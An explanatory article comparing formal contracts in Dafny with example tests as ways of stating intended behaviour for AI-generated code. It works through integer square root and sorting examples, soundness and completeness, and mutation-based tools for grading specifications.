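# Formal specifications and example tests as statements of intent for AI-generated code

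## What forms can a statement of intended program behaviour take?

The intent behind a program is what the person who asked for it wants, whether or not it is written down. The code may do something different, and to notice the difference, people need a second description of the behaviour, separate from the code. Programmers have two main ways of writing one. An example test pairs one chosen input with the output or effect that the program should produce for it. A formal specification states, in a notation that a machine can check, a condition that the program must meet on every input it accepts. Tests and specifications each record part of the intent.

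A developer can describe a function in a sentence of English, and may accept the code a language model returns with little or no review. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how ambiguous such a sentence can be with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], keeping one copy of each number gives [1,2,3,4], while dropping every number that occurs more than once gives [1,3,4]. A typical model reply is one line of Python that keeps one copy of each, which is wrong for a user who meant the other reading. A human colleague might have asked which was meant. The model picks a reading based on patterns in its training data, and rereading the request won't show that it picked the wrong one.

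One example test separates the two readings: [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4]. Lahiri instead uses two general conditions. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. These conditions apply to any list, but they don't specify the order of the result or how often each number appears in it. For the same input, [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] also satisfy them. The example test specifies both order and repetition, but only for that one list.

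### One function, two tests and a contract

The integer square root of x is the largest whole number whose square is no bigger than x. A simple program to compute it starts at r = 0 and adds 1 to r while (r+1)² ≤ x. For x = 8, it compares 1, 4 and 9 with 8, and stops with r = 2.

Two example tests for this function are that 2 gives 1 and that 8 gives 2. A contract for it has two parts. The precondition, which must hold before anyone calls the function, is x ≥ 0. The postcondition, which must hold of the result when the function returns, is r² ≤ x and (r+1)² > x: r is not too big, and the next number up would be. For each x from 0 upwards exactly one integer meets that condition. Here is the function with its contract in Dafny, a programming language that has contracts built in and a verifier that tries to prove them:

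```
method Isqrt(x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures r * r <= x && (r + 1) * (r + 1) > x
{
  r := 0;
  while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= x
    invariant r * r <= x
  {
    r := r + 1;
  }
}
```

The contract contains nothing about loops or counting. In *Integer square root*, Marché uses essentially the same contract, adding that the result is not negative, for two quite different algorithms in Why3, another verification tool. One algorithm counts upwards, and the other uses Newton's method.

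A precondition divides responsibility between a function's author and its caller. According to the official Dafny guide, the caller must make the precondition true and may then rely on the postcondition, while the author may assume the precondition and must ensure the postcondition holds. Given x = −1, the loop above stops immediately and returns 0, which fails the postcondition because 0² ≤ −1 is false. No integer has a square of −1 or less, so the contract excludes negative inputs, and the function may do anything with them.

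The remaining annotation is the invariant, r² ≤ x. A loop invariant is a condition that holds each time the program checks whether to run the loop body. Objects can also have invariants, which hold between calls. Leino's *Developing Verified Programs with Dafny* describes a queue that keeps its elements in an array between positions m and n. Part of the queue's invariant is that m never passes n and n never passes the end of the array. Each operation may assume this when it starts and must leave it true when it ends.

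Contracts come from Tony Hoare's program logic. Bertrand Meyer turned them into an everyday design method called Design by Contract and built support for them into his language Eiffel. Interest in them has revived because models write code faster than people can review it, and because a programmer who only says what they want leaves what *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) calls "a large gap" between the intent and the code.

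### What a verifier does with a contract

Dafny checks a program without running it. *Using Dafny, an Automatic Program Verifier*, by Herbert, Leino and Quaresma, describes how Dafny translates the program and its annotations into a simpler intermediate language, Boogie. The Boogie tool turns the translation into logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to a solver named Z3. If Z3 proves them all, the program meets its contract.

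For the integer square root, the conditions that matter most are short enough to check by hand:

1. The invariant holds at the start. If x ≥ 0, then 0² ≤ x.
2. Each pass keeps it true. If r² ≤ x and (r+1)² ≤ x, then the new value of r, which is r+1, also has a square no bigger than x.
3. The invariant is strong enough at the end. The loop stops only when (r+1)² > x, and together with r² ≤ x that is the postcondition.

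For each of these, the solver looks for a counterexample, meaning numbers that make the "if" part true and the "then" part false. If none exists, the statement is proved. Together, the three proofs cover every x from 0 upwards.

The proof must also show that the loop ends, usually by naming a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot go below zero. Here x − r is such a quantity. Marché writes one explicitly into his counting version and adds an invariant that the counter is never negative.

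The verifier needs the invariant, even though it may look redundant to someone reading the code, because a loop can run any number of times and the verifier cannot follow every possibility. It uses the invariant in place of the loop's history. Without the invariant in the program above, the verifier can establish only that (r+1)² > x after the loop. That would allow r to be a million, so Dafny cannot prove r² ≤ x and reports an error in a correct program. Leino considers this reliance on invariants the most important difference between reasoning about programs and just executing them.

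Calls are verified in the same way, using the function's contract instead of its body. The Dafny guide has a method Abs that returns the absolute value of an integer, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. Another method calls Abs(3) and asserts that the result is 3. Running the code would give 3, but Dafny rejects the assertion because the proof must hold for every method that satisfies the postcondition, including one that always returns 0. Dafny can prove the assertion if we add a postcondition that the result equals x when x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. The square root contract is already strong enough. Marché's file includes a small program that calls the function on 17, with the postcondition that the result is 4, and the contract allows no other value.

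This arrangement keeps verification fast because Dafny can verify each method separately. It also lets an AI model replace the whole body of a method without invalidating any proofs about its callers, as long as the new body meets the old contract. However, proofs about callers can rely only on what the contract states.

A proof can fail even when the program is correct. The Dafny guide gives two main causes of failure: the code and the specification disagree, or they agree but the verifier cannot prove it. Herbert and colleagues illustrate the second with a method that takes three integers, a, b and c, and returns true unless all three are positive and a³ + b³ = c³. By Fermat's last theorem, no such integers exist, so the method always returns true, but Dafny cannot verify this.

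### Stating behaviour and checking it

Lahiri distinguishes a specification, which is a statement of what the code should do, from verification, which is checking whether the code does it. The specification and the proof are easy to confuse because Dafny presents them side by side. There are three ways to verify code, which differ in how many inputs they cover.

If a model writes the square root loop with < instead of ≤, the loop continues only while (r+1)² < x and gives the wrong result for positive perfect squares. For x = 4, it stops at 1 instead of 2.

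Testing runs the program on inputs chosen beforehand. Both example tests (input 2 returns 1, input 8 returns 2) still pass. Checking the full contract on those two runs would not reveal an error either, because both outputs are correct.

A runtime check evaluates the contract on every run, including runs in production. It detects the error only when a caller passes in 4, and then it stops the program because (1+1)² > 4 is false. The error has already happened by then, but stopping the program keeps it from spreading. Runtime checks also add some time to each call.

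A proof covers all inputs before the program runs. With the faulty loop, the third obligation above fails because the loop can stop when (r+1)² equals x. One counterexample is r = 1, x = 4.

Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, value contracts because they are part of the code, so a tool can evaluate the same contract during tests or try to prove it. Contracts also help locate bugs. If a test breaks a precondition, the bug is in the caller, but if the precondition held and the postcondition fails, the bug is in the function.

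Huang and colleagues point out that even a proof covering all inputs assumes that the compiler and hardware preserve the meaning of the program's text. They also note that some properties, such as performance and fault tolerance, may be hard to state formally. A function can therefore be proved correct against its specification and still be too slow to use.

### The range from tests to whole languages

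Lahiri arranges the checkable forms along a line, from the most partial to the most complete.

| Form | An instance | How the code comes to agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| Example tests | The integer square root of 8 is 2 | Someone runs the program on the chosen input |
| Runtime contracts | A Python assertion that `r*r <= x < (r+1)*(r+1)` | The program evaluates the assertion whenever it runs |
| Logical contracts | The `ensures` line of the Dafny method above | A verifier proves it for all inputs |
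| Domain-specific languages | A network message format in the language 3D | A tool generates the code from the specification |

For the integer square root, the runtime contract and the logical contract are the same formula. They differ when a condition cannot be executed. A Dafny specification may range over all the integers, which no run could finish checking. It may also use ghost variables, which exist only for the proof and are left out of the compiled program. Leino's queue, for example, stores its elements in an array and uses a ghost variable to represent them as a plain sequence, in order. The postcondition for adding an element is that the new sequence is the old one with the element on the end, so a reader of the contract doesn't need to know how the array works. The class invariant relates the sequence to the array.

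Domain-specific languages differ from the other forms because a compiler generates the program from the specification, which leaves no separate program to check. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system in which models translate the prose of internet standards into 3D, a small language for binary message formats. A verified compiler then produces the parser in C or Rust. The system has done this for 20 network formats. The approach depends on a narrow domain, so a language for describing packets cannot be used to specify an integer square root function.

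Lahiri ranks the forms by what each can express, which doesn't determine how strong a particular specification is. A logical contract can be nearly empty, and a dozen well-chosen tests may catch more errors than a careless postcondition. Leino acknowledges that the strength of a specification is an engineering choice, a trade-off between assurance and the effort it takes. In one of his examples, the contract for a method that copies a tree's elements into an array doesn't specify their order or how many times each may appear.

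Lahiri's line includes only forms that a machine can check, so it leaves out prose. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) compares a wider range of specifications that a coding agent can receive: the bare task description, prose requirements in a fixed template (for individual cases or whole classes of input), executable tests, bare function signatures, contracts on single functions, and invariants that span the program. Prose can state a general rule, such as "Return the largest whole number whose square is at most x", which is about as precise as the Dafny version, though no verifier will accept it.

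### Sound and complete specifications

A specification can be wrong in two directions, by ruling out too much or too little. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject behaviour that is correct, and complete if it does reject behaviour that is incorrect. In terms of sets, let I be all the pairs of input and output that the user would accept, and S all the pairs that the specification admits. Then

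- the specification is sound when I ⊆ S;
- the specification is complete when S ⊆ I.

If the square root contract is reduced to r² ≤ x, it is sound, because every right answer passes. But it is badly incomplete, because 0 also passes for every x, so a program that always returns 0 would verify. The contract r ≥ 0 and r² = x, which someone might easily write in a hurry, is complete because it admits no wrong answer. It is unsound because it rejects 2 as the answer for 8, and no program could satisfy it for that input. The two example tests are sound but incomplete, since they admit any output for every input except 2 and 8.

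A verifier will often expose an unsound specification, because a correct program fails to meet it, but it will not expose an incomplete one. The extreme case is the postcondition `ensures true`, which every program meets. A precondition that can never hold has the same effect, because it rules out every input. Milder cases look reasonable. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that returns the largest element of an array, with the postcondition that the result is at least as large as every element. The method verifies, but so would one that returned 100 for [3,1,4,1,5].

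The same paper measures soundness and completeness against the program, not against anyone's intent. This is sensible when the task is to describe existing code but can mislead otherwise. For example, the model answered "remove duplicates" with one line of code that keeps one copy of each number in order of first appearance. A specification that describes this behaviour exactly is sound and complete relative to the program, but neither sound nor complete relative to the intent of a user who wanted [1,3,4].

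Some authors use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound when everything it admits is intended, and complete when it admits everything intended. One of its examples is a function that should return the last position at which a list steps down, or −1 if it never does. A model's specification for this function also allowed −1 for lists that do step down, such as [6,0,1,2,3], where the answer should be 1. The paper describes that specification as complete but unsound, whereas in Lahiri's terms it is sound but incomplete. Comparing the paper's percentages for "sound" and "complete" specifications with figures from work that follows Lahiri's usage therefore requires swapping them first.

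Under either convention, the set I exists only in the user's head. No tool can compute whether a specification matches it, so researchers use substitutes: reference outputs that someone has judged correct, deliberately wrong outputs, and mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate change.

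## How much behaviour do examples and contracts each leave open?

A set of tests and a contract each allow some programs and exclude the rest. We can compare them by counting the programs that each allows but the user would reject.

We can count the possible behaviours of a small function, such as the integer square root with inputs and outputs limited to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Different programs can compute the same function, so it is simpler to count functions, meaning complete tables with one output for each of the ten inputs. With ten possible outputs for each input, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, functions, and only one is correct.

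Six example tests fill in six rows. The other four are free, which leaves 10⁴ = 10,000 functions whichever six inputs the author picks.

One half of the postcondition, r² ≤ x, allows one result for x = 0, two (0 and 1) for each input from 1 to 3, three for each input from 4 to 8, and four for 9. On its own, it leaves 1 × 2³ × 3⁵ × 4 = 7,776 functions, about as many as six examples leave. The other half, (r+1)² > x, leaves about 1.7 billion on its own, more than the one billion that a single example leaves, but only one function satisfies both halves.

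The comparison depends heavily on the range of inputs. If inputs run from 0 to 99 and results still run from 0 to 9, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible functions. Six examples leave 10⁹⁴ of them. The half-contract leaves about 10⁸², roughly as many as eighteen examples would. The full contract still leaves one, and examples would have to cover all hundred inputs to do the same.

These counts treat all functions alike, but programmers don't pick functions at random. Most of the 10,000 that pass six tests are arbitrary tables that nobody would write, unless the author (human or model) is fitting the code to the tests. But the 7,776 that never return too large a result include the function that always returns 0, which is about the shortest program there is, and the faulty loop with < in place of ≤, which goes wrong on 1, 4 and 9. The single example that 4 gives 2 excludes the faulty loop, while six examples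 drawn from the other seven inputs do not.

Wrong programs do pass their tests in practice. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, examined HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. One problem asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, which does not keep their order. It passed all the original tests but failed when both lists were [6,8,1]. With about 80 times as many tests, the success rates of 26 models fell by up to 19 to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The researchers generated the inputs automatically and ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs, but someone asking for a program that doesn't exist yet has no reference solution to run.

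### Unseen inputs and several right answers

A contract covers inputs that its author never thought about, and it can also allow several answers to the same input. Suppose a build tool has to put four tasks in order, with A before B and C before D. Six orders (called topological orders) meet both conditions. The contract requires each task to appear exactly once, and after any task it depends on, so it accepts all six. An example test that expects A, B, C, D accepts only that order, so it fails a program that returns C, D, A, B, even though the user would be happy with the result. This makes the test unsound in Lahiri's sense. A tester can avoid the problem by checking the dependencies instead of comparing the output with a stored list, which means evaluating the contract on one input.

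The five extra orders are open because the user doesn't care which one the program produces, so a large set of admissible programs is not a defect in itself.

Examples work better than contracts when someone knows the answer in one case but has no general rule. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which a model's candidate programs give different outputs and asks the developer about them. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. A developer who answers no has settled that repeats don't count, without knowing the word "multiset" or writing a quantifier. Among all possible functions, that answer excludes very little, since it rules out only one output for one input. But TiCoder is choosing between a few programs that a model wrote, and the answer can remove every candidate that keeps repeats.

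### Short contracts for long programs

Contracts are most concise where a correct answer is easy to recognise but hard to produce. Sorting is the standard example, but people writing a contract for it regularly leave out part of what it requires.

The weakest contract for a sorting function is its type, which requires only that it takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers. Lecture notes from Northeastern University point out that a function returning its input unchanged meets this contract. If the contract requires only that the output be as long as the input, a program that sorts in decreasing order meets it, as Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi observe in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026). If it requires only increasing order, a loop can meet it by overwriting the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on, as the University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification*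 shows. F*'s Quicksort tutorial, *Case Study*, starts with a contract that also requires the output to have the same members as the input, but warns that a program may still keep only one of several equal elements. A permutation clause prevents this by requiring every value to occur as often in the output as in the input.

| Contract for sorting | A wrong program it admits | Its output for [3,1,3] |
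|---|---|---|
| Returns a list of integers | Returns the input | [3,1,3] |
| Same length as the input | Sorts in decreasing order | [3,3,1] |
| Increasing order | Writes 1, 2, 3, … | [1,2,3] |
| Increasing order, same members | Drops repeats | [1,3] |
| Increasing order, permutation of the input | None | – |

The single example test "[3,1,3] gives [1,3,3]" excludes all four wrong programs.

A contract that requires the output to be a sorted permutation of the input allows only one output for each list of integers. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction on the length of the list. Two sorted arrangements of the same numbers must both begin with the smallest number. Removing that number from each leaves two shorter sorted arrangements of the same numbers, so the argument repeats until both are empty.

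Course material from Princeton University states the full contract for a sorting function `f` in one line: for every list `al`, `Permutation al (f al) /\ sorted (f al)`. The definitions of the two properties add to its length, but it doesn't grow with the algorithm. *Loop invariants* (2012) uses essentially the same contract for a family of sorting algorithms. The contract is only a little shorter than insertion sort, which takes a few lines, but it can be much shorter than a heavily optimised sort, and the reader doesn't have to understand the optimisations.

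Even this contract can leave the order of some elements open. If the elements are records sorted by one field, such as age, two records with the same age may come out in either order. A user who wants them to stay in their original order needs to add a clause requiring a stable sort.

Published contracts have gaps like these too. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) documents several in DafnySynthesis, a set of Dafny problems. One contract failed to require that elements taken from an array keep their relative order. Another, for a method that finds the first occurrence of a value, required any non-negative answer to be a position holding that value, but not the first one. Lahiri discusses a Dafny contract for finding the common elements of two lists. It required everything in the result to be in both inputs, without repeats, so an empty list always passed. The corrected version also requires the result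 to contain every element the inputs share.

Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. In the Quicksort tutorial, the first contract for the step that splits a list in two requires only that the lengths of the parts add up to the length of the whole. That is enough to prove that the recursion ends, and the author proves the other properties separately when the correctness proof needs them.

### Contracts as long as the code

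Many programs have no short description to find, because what the user wants is a list of rules. Imagine an income tax with nothing to pay on the first 10,000, a rate of 20% from there to 50,000, and 40% above that. In Dafny, rounding down to whole units:

```
function Tax(income: int): int
  requires income >= 0
  ensures income <= 10000 ==> Tax(income) == 0
  ensures 10000 < income <= 50000 ==> Tax(income) == (income - 10000) / 5
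  ensures income > 50000 ==> Tax(income) == 8000 + (income - 50000) * 2 / 5
{
  if income <= 10000 then 0
  else if income <= 50000 then (income - 10000) / 5
  else 8000 + (income - 50000) * 2 / 5
}
```

The contract allows only one function, but it repeats the rules in the code. Writing the rules twice can catch a mistake in one copy, but not a misreading of the tax law that appears in both, which is a real danger if the same model writes both.

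A shorter, partial condition may be more useful here, such as requiring that earning one more unit never adds more than one unit of tax. A common mistake is to apply the 40% rate to the whole income once it passes 50,000, which makes the tax jump from 8,000 to 20,000 on one extra unit of income. The condition catches this mistake without specifying any rate or threshold. Because it compares two calls, it would normally be a separate lemma in Dafny. A worked example from the tax office, such as a tax of 12,000 on an income of 60,000, also catches the mistake, and it comes from someone other than the programmer.

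Prasetya and colleagues wrote full postconditions in Python for 40 short tasks adapted from HumanEval, and 17 of them needed an explicit loop or recursion, which gives some idea of how often a full postcondition is itself a small program. They chose the tasks to cover a range of difficulty, so the proportion is weak evidence about software in general. One of the 17 is for an encoder that shifts letters around the alphabet, keeps their case, shifts digits, turns each run of spaces into a dash, and leaves other characters alone. A full contract would probably have to repeat those rules. One example test settles whether a vertical tab counts as a space, which the prose description leaves unclear.

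Contracts for formatting code often leave open choices that matter to the user. *On formalism in specifications* (2016) recounts the history of a toy problem, breaking text into lines, that Peter Naur published in 1969 with a program and a proof, and that Bertrand Meyer later used to compare prose specifications with a formal one. An obvious contract is to break only between words, keep every line within the limit, and use as few lines as possible. With a limit of three characters, this contract allows "a b c" to become either "a b" followed by "c" or "a" followed by "b c". A user who wants each line as full as possible before the next one starts accepts only the first, and a contract for that rule comes close to describing the loop that implements it.

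An even smaller case is `leftpad`, which adds a character c to the left of a string s until it is n characters long. In Python, the code is `c * (n - len(s)) + s`. A full contract needs three clauses: the length of the result is n or the length of s, whichever is larger; the result ends with s; and everything before that is c. This contract is longer than the code, and it may still not be what users want. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses proved versions of `leftpad` that guarantee the right number of characters but not the right width on the screen. Five copies of "|" and five of "M" have the same length but, in many fonts, very different widths. A contract about width would have to deal with Unicode, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long.

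### What a functional contract leaves out

Only one function satisfies the full square root contract, but any number of programs can compute it. For x = 10¹⁸, the loop that counts upwards makes a billion passes, while Newton's method needs a few dozen. Both meet the contract, and the proof that the loop ends does not limit how long it takes. The Princeton University material includes an explicit note that its proofs do not cover the efficiency of its sort.

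This is partly by design. Course notes from Queen's University advise that a specification should describe what a program does and "as little as possible about how or why", so that developers stay free to use another technique. An author who cares about speed can add a ghost variable that counts a loop's iterations and cap it in the postcondition, but it is usually easier to run the program on a large input with a time limit. Specifications also leave memory use and readability open.

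### When a contract is stronger than a set of tests

Usually, neither a partial contract nor a test suite is stronger than the other, though people often call contracts stronger. One statement is at least as strong as another if every program that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The square-root contract r² ≤ x is not stronger than the example "4 gives 2", because a program that always returns 0 satisfies the contract but fails the example. The example isn't stronger either, because it allows any answer for 9, including answers that violate the contract.

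A contract that at least one program can meet is at least as strong as a set of exact-output tests when, on every tested input, its precondition holds and its postcondition allows only the expected output. If the postcondition allowed a second output, a program could return it, meet the contract and fail the test. The contract is strictly stronger if it also restricts the output on some untested input. The full contracts for the integer square root and for sorting integers are strictly stronger than any finite set of correct output tests. The contract for ordering tasks is not, because a test that expects A, B, C, D also rejects correct programs that return another valid order.

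The comparison also assumes that something enforces the contract on every input, not only during test runs. A test of something the contract doesn't cover, such as a time limit or the error message for a negative number, rules out programs that even a proved contract allows.

A partial contract and a few examples usually exclude different programs, so using both can leave far fewer programs than either alone. For inputs from 0 to 9, six examples leave 10,000 functions, and the partial contract r² ≤ x leaves 7,776. Together they leave at most 108, and as few as 8 if the examples cover the inputs from 4 to 9, where the contract allows the most outputs.

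## How can test suites and specifications be graded on one scale?

When the possible inputs and outputs are few enough to list, we can count the functions that a contract or a set of tests allows. Ordinary programs have too many, so researchers use a sample of wrong programs instead. They make many mutants (slightly altered copies) of a program and measure the share that the contract or tests reject, which is called the mutation score.

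A test suite rejects a mutant if at least one test fails on it. A contract rejects a mutant if the mutant breaks the postcondition on at least one input that meets the precondition. Both can therefore be scored by the percentage of mutants they reject.

### Four wrong square roots

The table applies this to four mutants of the integer square root program. The tests check that an input of 2 gives 1 and an input of 8 gives 2.

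| Mutant | Two tests | Half-contract r² ≤ x | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
| Loop test uses < in place of ≤ | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |
| Returns r + 1 | Reject | Rejects | Rejects |
| Caps the result at 3 | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |
| Mutation score | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The full contract rejects the second mutant, which returns 0 for x = 1, because (0+1)² > 1 is false. It also rejects the capped program, which returns 3 for x = 16, because (3+1)² > 16 is false.

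These mutation scores rank the two tests above the half-contract, but counting the functions each one allows reverses the order. For inputs and outputs from 0 to 9, the two tests allow 100 million functions and the half-contract allows 7,776. A mutation score depends as much on the choice of mutants as on the tests or the contract. The half-contract scores badly here because three of the four mutants never return too large a result, the only mistake it excludes. Against four mutants that return too large a result, but only on inputs other than 2 and 8, it would score 100% and the tests 0%.

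If we add a third test, which checks that 16 gives 4, the tests score 100%, the same as the full contract. But a program that caps the result at 4 instead of 3 still passes all three tests.

A specification can also get a perfect score by rejecting every program. The contract r ≥ 0 and r² = x rejects all four mutants, but it also rejects the original, correct program. The score is therefore meaningful only if the specification accepts the original program.

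### Changing the program

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that applies this method to Dafny. The tool starts from a program that Dafny has verified and works in four steps.

1. The tool searches the program for places where one of its 40 mutation operators applies. A mutation operator is a rule for making a change, such as replacing <= with < or deleting a statement.
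2. It makes one change in one place and leaves the specification alone. It does this for every operator and every place, so each change gives one mutant.
3. Dafny checks the names and types in each mutant, and the tool discards the invalid ones.
4. Dafny tries to verify each remaining mutant against the original specification, by default for up to 20 seconds. A mutant that verifies has survived, which suggests that the specification may be too weak.

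The mutation score leaves out invalid mutants and those for which Dafny ran out of time.

Thirty of the operators come from mutation tools for other languages, such as Java and Python. For the other ten, the researchers read 1,475 changes to public Dafny projects whose descriptions suggested a bug fix, and reversed the fixes to recreate the mistakes. One of these operators swaps two arguments in a call, and another puts the wrong variable in an expression.

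The tool made 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants. Across all mutants pooled together, 72% were rejected, because programs with more mutants tended to have lower rejection rates. Both figures are weak measures of how good the postconditions were, since 1,044 of the 2,747 methods and functions had no precondition or postcondition. Dafny can reject a mutant of one of these only if the change breaks something else, such as the proof of a caller.

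The researchers therefore looked at surviving mutants in methods that did have postconditions. There were 11,035, too many to read, so one person spent eight hours reading the 284 in 24 randomly chosen files. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 50 remained unclear, and 77 pointed to real weaknesses in five specifications.

One of the five is the common-elements contract, which lets an empty list pass. Slightly simplified, its main postcondition is a one-way implication:

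```
ensures forall n :: n in result ==> n in a[..] && n in b[..]
```

The only other postcondition forbids repeats. The program loops through the first array, and an `if` block adds each shared element to the result. A mutant without that block always returns an empty list. Dafny verifies this mutant, because an empty list has no elements that could break either condition.

Replacing `==>` with `<==>` fixes this by making the implication run both ways. Dafny then needs another loop invariant, that the result contains every shared element the loop has visited so far. With both changes, Dafny still verifies the original program but rejects the mutant.

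Another of the five contracts does nearly the same job and has the same gap, but only two surviving mutants revealed it there, compared with eleven in the first contract. The number of survivors is therefore a poor measure of how much a contract leaves out. A third contract, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value.

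The 157 harmless survivors are called equivalent mutants, and they are the main practical problem with the method. In the square root program, we could change the loop test from (r+1)² ≤ x to (r+1)² < x + 1. The two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, so no sound contract can reject this mutant. Even a perfect contract can therefore score less than 100%. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. More than half of the survivors that Amaral and colleagues read were equivalent mutants.

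The score can also be too high, because Dafny rejects a mutant whenever it can't complete the proof. Suppose the only postcondition of the square root program is (r+1)² > x, and a mutant counts upwards in twos. The loop still stops only when (r+1)² > x, so the mutant meets the contract. But it breaks the invariant r² ≤ x, which is still in the program, so Dafny rejects it. This rejection raises the contract's score, even though the contract allows the wrong program.

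Small edits may also poorly represent the mistakes people and models make. The specifications rejected 73% of the mutants from the 30 borrowed operators and 67% of those from the ten based on developers' fixes, which suggests that realistic mistakes are somewhat harder to detect. Part of the difference may come from equivalent mutants, though. One of the ten new operators swaps neighbouring statements, which often leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and about 60% of its mutants survived. Other studies, such as nl2postcond, which examines postconditions written by models, get their wrong programs from language models.

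### Changing the contract or the expected output

MutDafny changes the program and keeps the contract, while one technique in IronSpec does the reverse. Goldweber and colleagues published IronSpec in 2024 and used it to find specification faults in verified systems. As Amaral and colleagues describe the technique, it strengthens the contract and runs Dafny on the same program again. If the proof succeeds, the program does more than the original contract requires, and the author could strengthen the contract. For example, the square root program still verifies after we add (r+1)² > x to the half-contract r² ≤ x. Across 14 Dafny methods, this technique found two specification faults.

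A failed proof is misleading here too. Changing `==>` to `<==>` in the common-elements contract would repair it, but if IronSpec made that change, the unmodified program would not verify because it lacks the extra invariant the proof needs. IronSpec would therefore not flag the contract's weakness.

Both tools compare the contract with what the program happens to do. Suppose several orders are valid for a set of tasks, but the program always returns A, B, C, D. The program might well verify against a stronger contract that required that order, even though the user never asked for it, so someone still has to decide whether the contract needs strengthening.

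A third approach, from Lahiri (2024) in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, grades a contract using tests and needs no program. Each test has an input and its expected output. For each test, Lahiri's tool generates a Dafny method whose body fixes the input and returns the expected output, and Dafny tries to prove the postcondition. If the proof succeeds for every test, the contract accepts all the expected outputs.

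The tool then changes each expected output in up to five ways and tries the proofs again, which should now fail. The contract's completeness score is the share of changed outputs it rejects. For example, if a test's expected output for the square root of 8 is 2, the changed outputs could be 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The half-contract r² ≤ x rejects 3, 4 and 5, so it scores 60%. The full contract rejects all five and scores 100%.

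A prover is useful even for a single input, because it can often reason about contracts that no program can execute, such as those that use ghost variables.

Lahiri also tried the common-elements contract. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the expected result is [4,5]. The contract rejects [6], because 6 isn't in both arrays, but it accepts the incomplete results [4] and [5]. It scored 0.6, although it was labelled "strong" in the dataset.

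He managed to run the tool on 64 of the dataset's 153 contracts. For most of them the scores agreed with the human labels, but at least two more "strong" contracts were incomplete. One was for a method that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list. The contract required only that no difference be larger than the result, so any sufficiently large number would pass. The tool also exposed mistakes in the tests, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25, so when a contract and a test disagree, either may be wrong.

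Lahiri acknowledges that a failed proof doesn't strictly show that the contract rejects an output. He counts it as a rejection only if Dafny has already proved the contract for all the original outputs. The two proofs then differ in a single value, and he conjectures that they need nearly the same reasoning. For some contracts, even the proof for the original outputs fails. To show that 97 is prime, for example, Dafny has to rule out every divisor from 2 to 96, which it may not manage without help.

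### Certificates instead of scores

A proof can also replace the sample of mutants. *VeriEquivBench* introduced an "equivalence score" that uses Dafny to check whether a contract allows any output besides the program's own. Its example is a method `Max(a, b)` that returns the larger of two integers, with the single postcondition that the result is at least a. Dafny tries to prove that any value meeting the postcondition equals the output of `Max`. The proof fails because `Max(1, 5)` returns 5, but the contract would also allow 1.

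If the proof succeeds, the contract allows only the program's output. In three earlier collections, 76% (DafnySynthesis), 61% (CloverBench) and 43% (DafnyBench) of the contracts passed this check. The contracts that didn't pass aren't necessarily all weak, because Dafny may have failed to find a proof.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, produce evidence in both directions. They define four cases, using A(x) for the set of outputs that the contract allows for input x:

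- **strong**: A(x) has exactly one member for every x that meets the precondition;
- **weak**: A(x) has more than one member for some such x;
- **infeasible**: A(x) is empty for some such x;
- **vacuous**: no x meets the precondition.

These definitions refer only to the contract, not to what the user wants. The contract for ordering tasks is weak by these definitions because it allows several orders, even if the user would be happy with any of them. The postcondition `ensures true` is also weak, not vacuous, even though any result satisfies it.

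To certify that a contract is weak, DafnyCert needs a second program that Dafny verifies against the same contract, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. For example, one method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. *VeriEquivBench* had labelled its contract strong, although the postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole method body with `result := 0`, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462 and the new one returns 0, which anyone can check by running both.

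To certify that a contract is strong, the tool writes a method that calls the original program twice on the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. For the integer square root, a simplified version is:

```
method IsqrtTwice(x: int) returns (r1: int, r2: int)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures r1 == r2
{
  r1 := Isqrt(x);
  r2 := Isqrt(x);
}
```

This looks trivial, because running the same code twice obviously gives the same answer. But Dafny uses only the contract of `Isqrt`, not its body, when it reasons about a call. It can prove that the results are equal only if the contract allows a single result. Here is the argument by hand:

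1. Each result r satisfies r² ≤ x < (r+1)². So r² < (r+1)², which means 2r + 1 > 0, and r can't be negative.
2. Suppose r1 is smaller than r2. Then r1 + 1 ≤ r2, so (r1+1)² ≤ r2² ≤ x.
3. But the contract also says that x < (r1+1)², which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes r2 < r1, so the results are equal.

With only half of the contract, r² ≤ x, the proof fails at step 1. For x = 8, the results could be 0 and 2, since both satisfy this condition.

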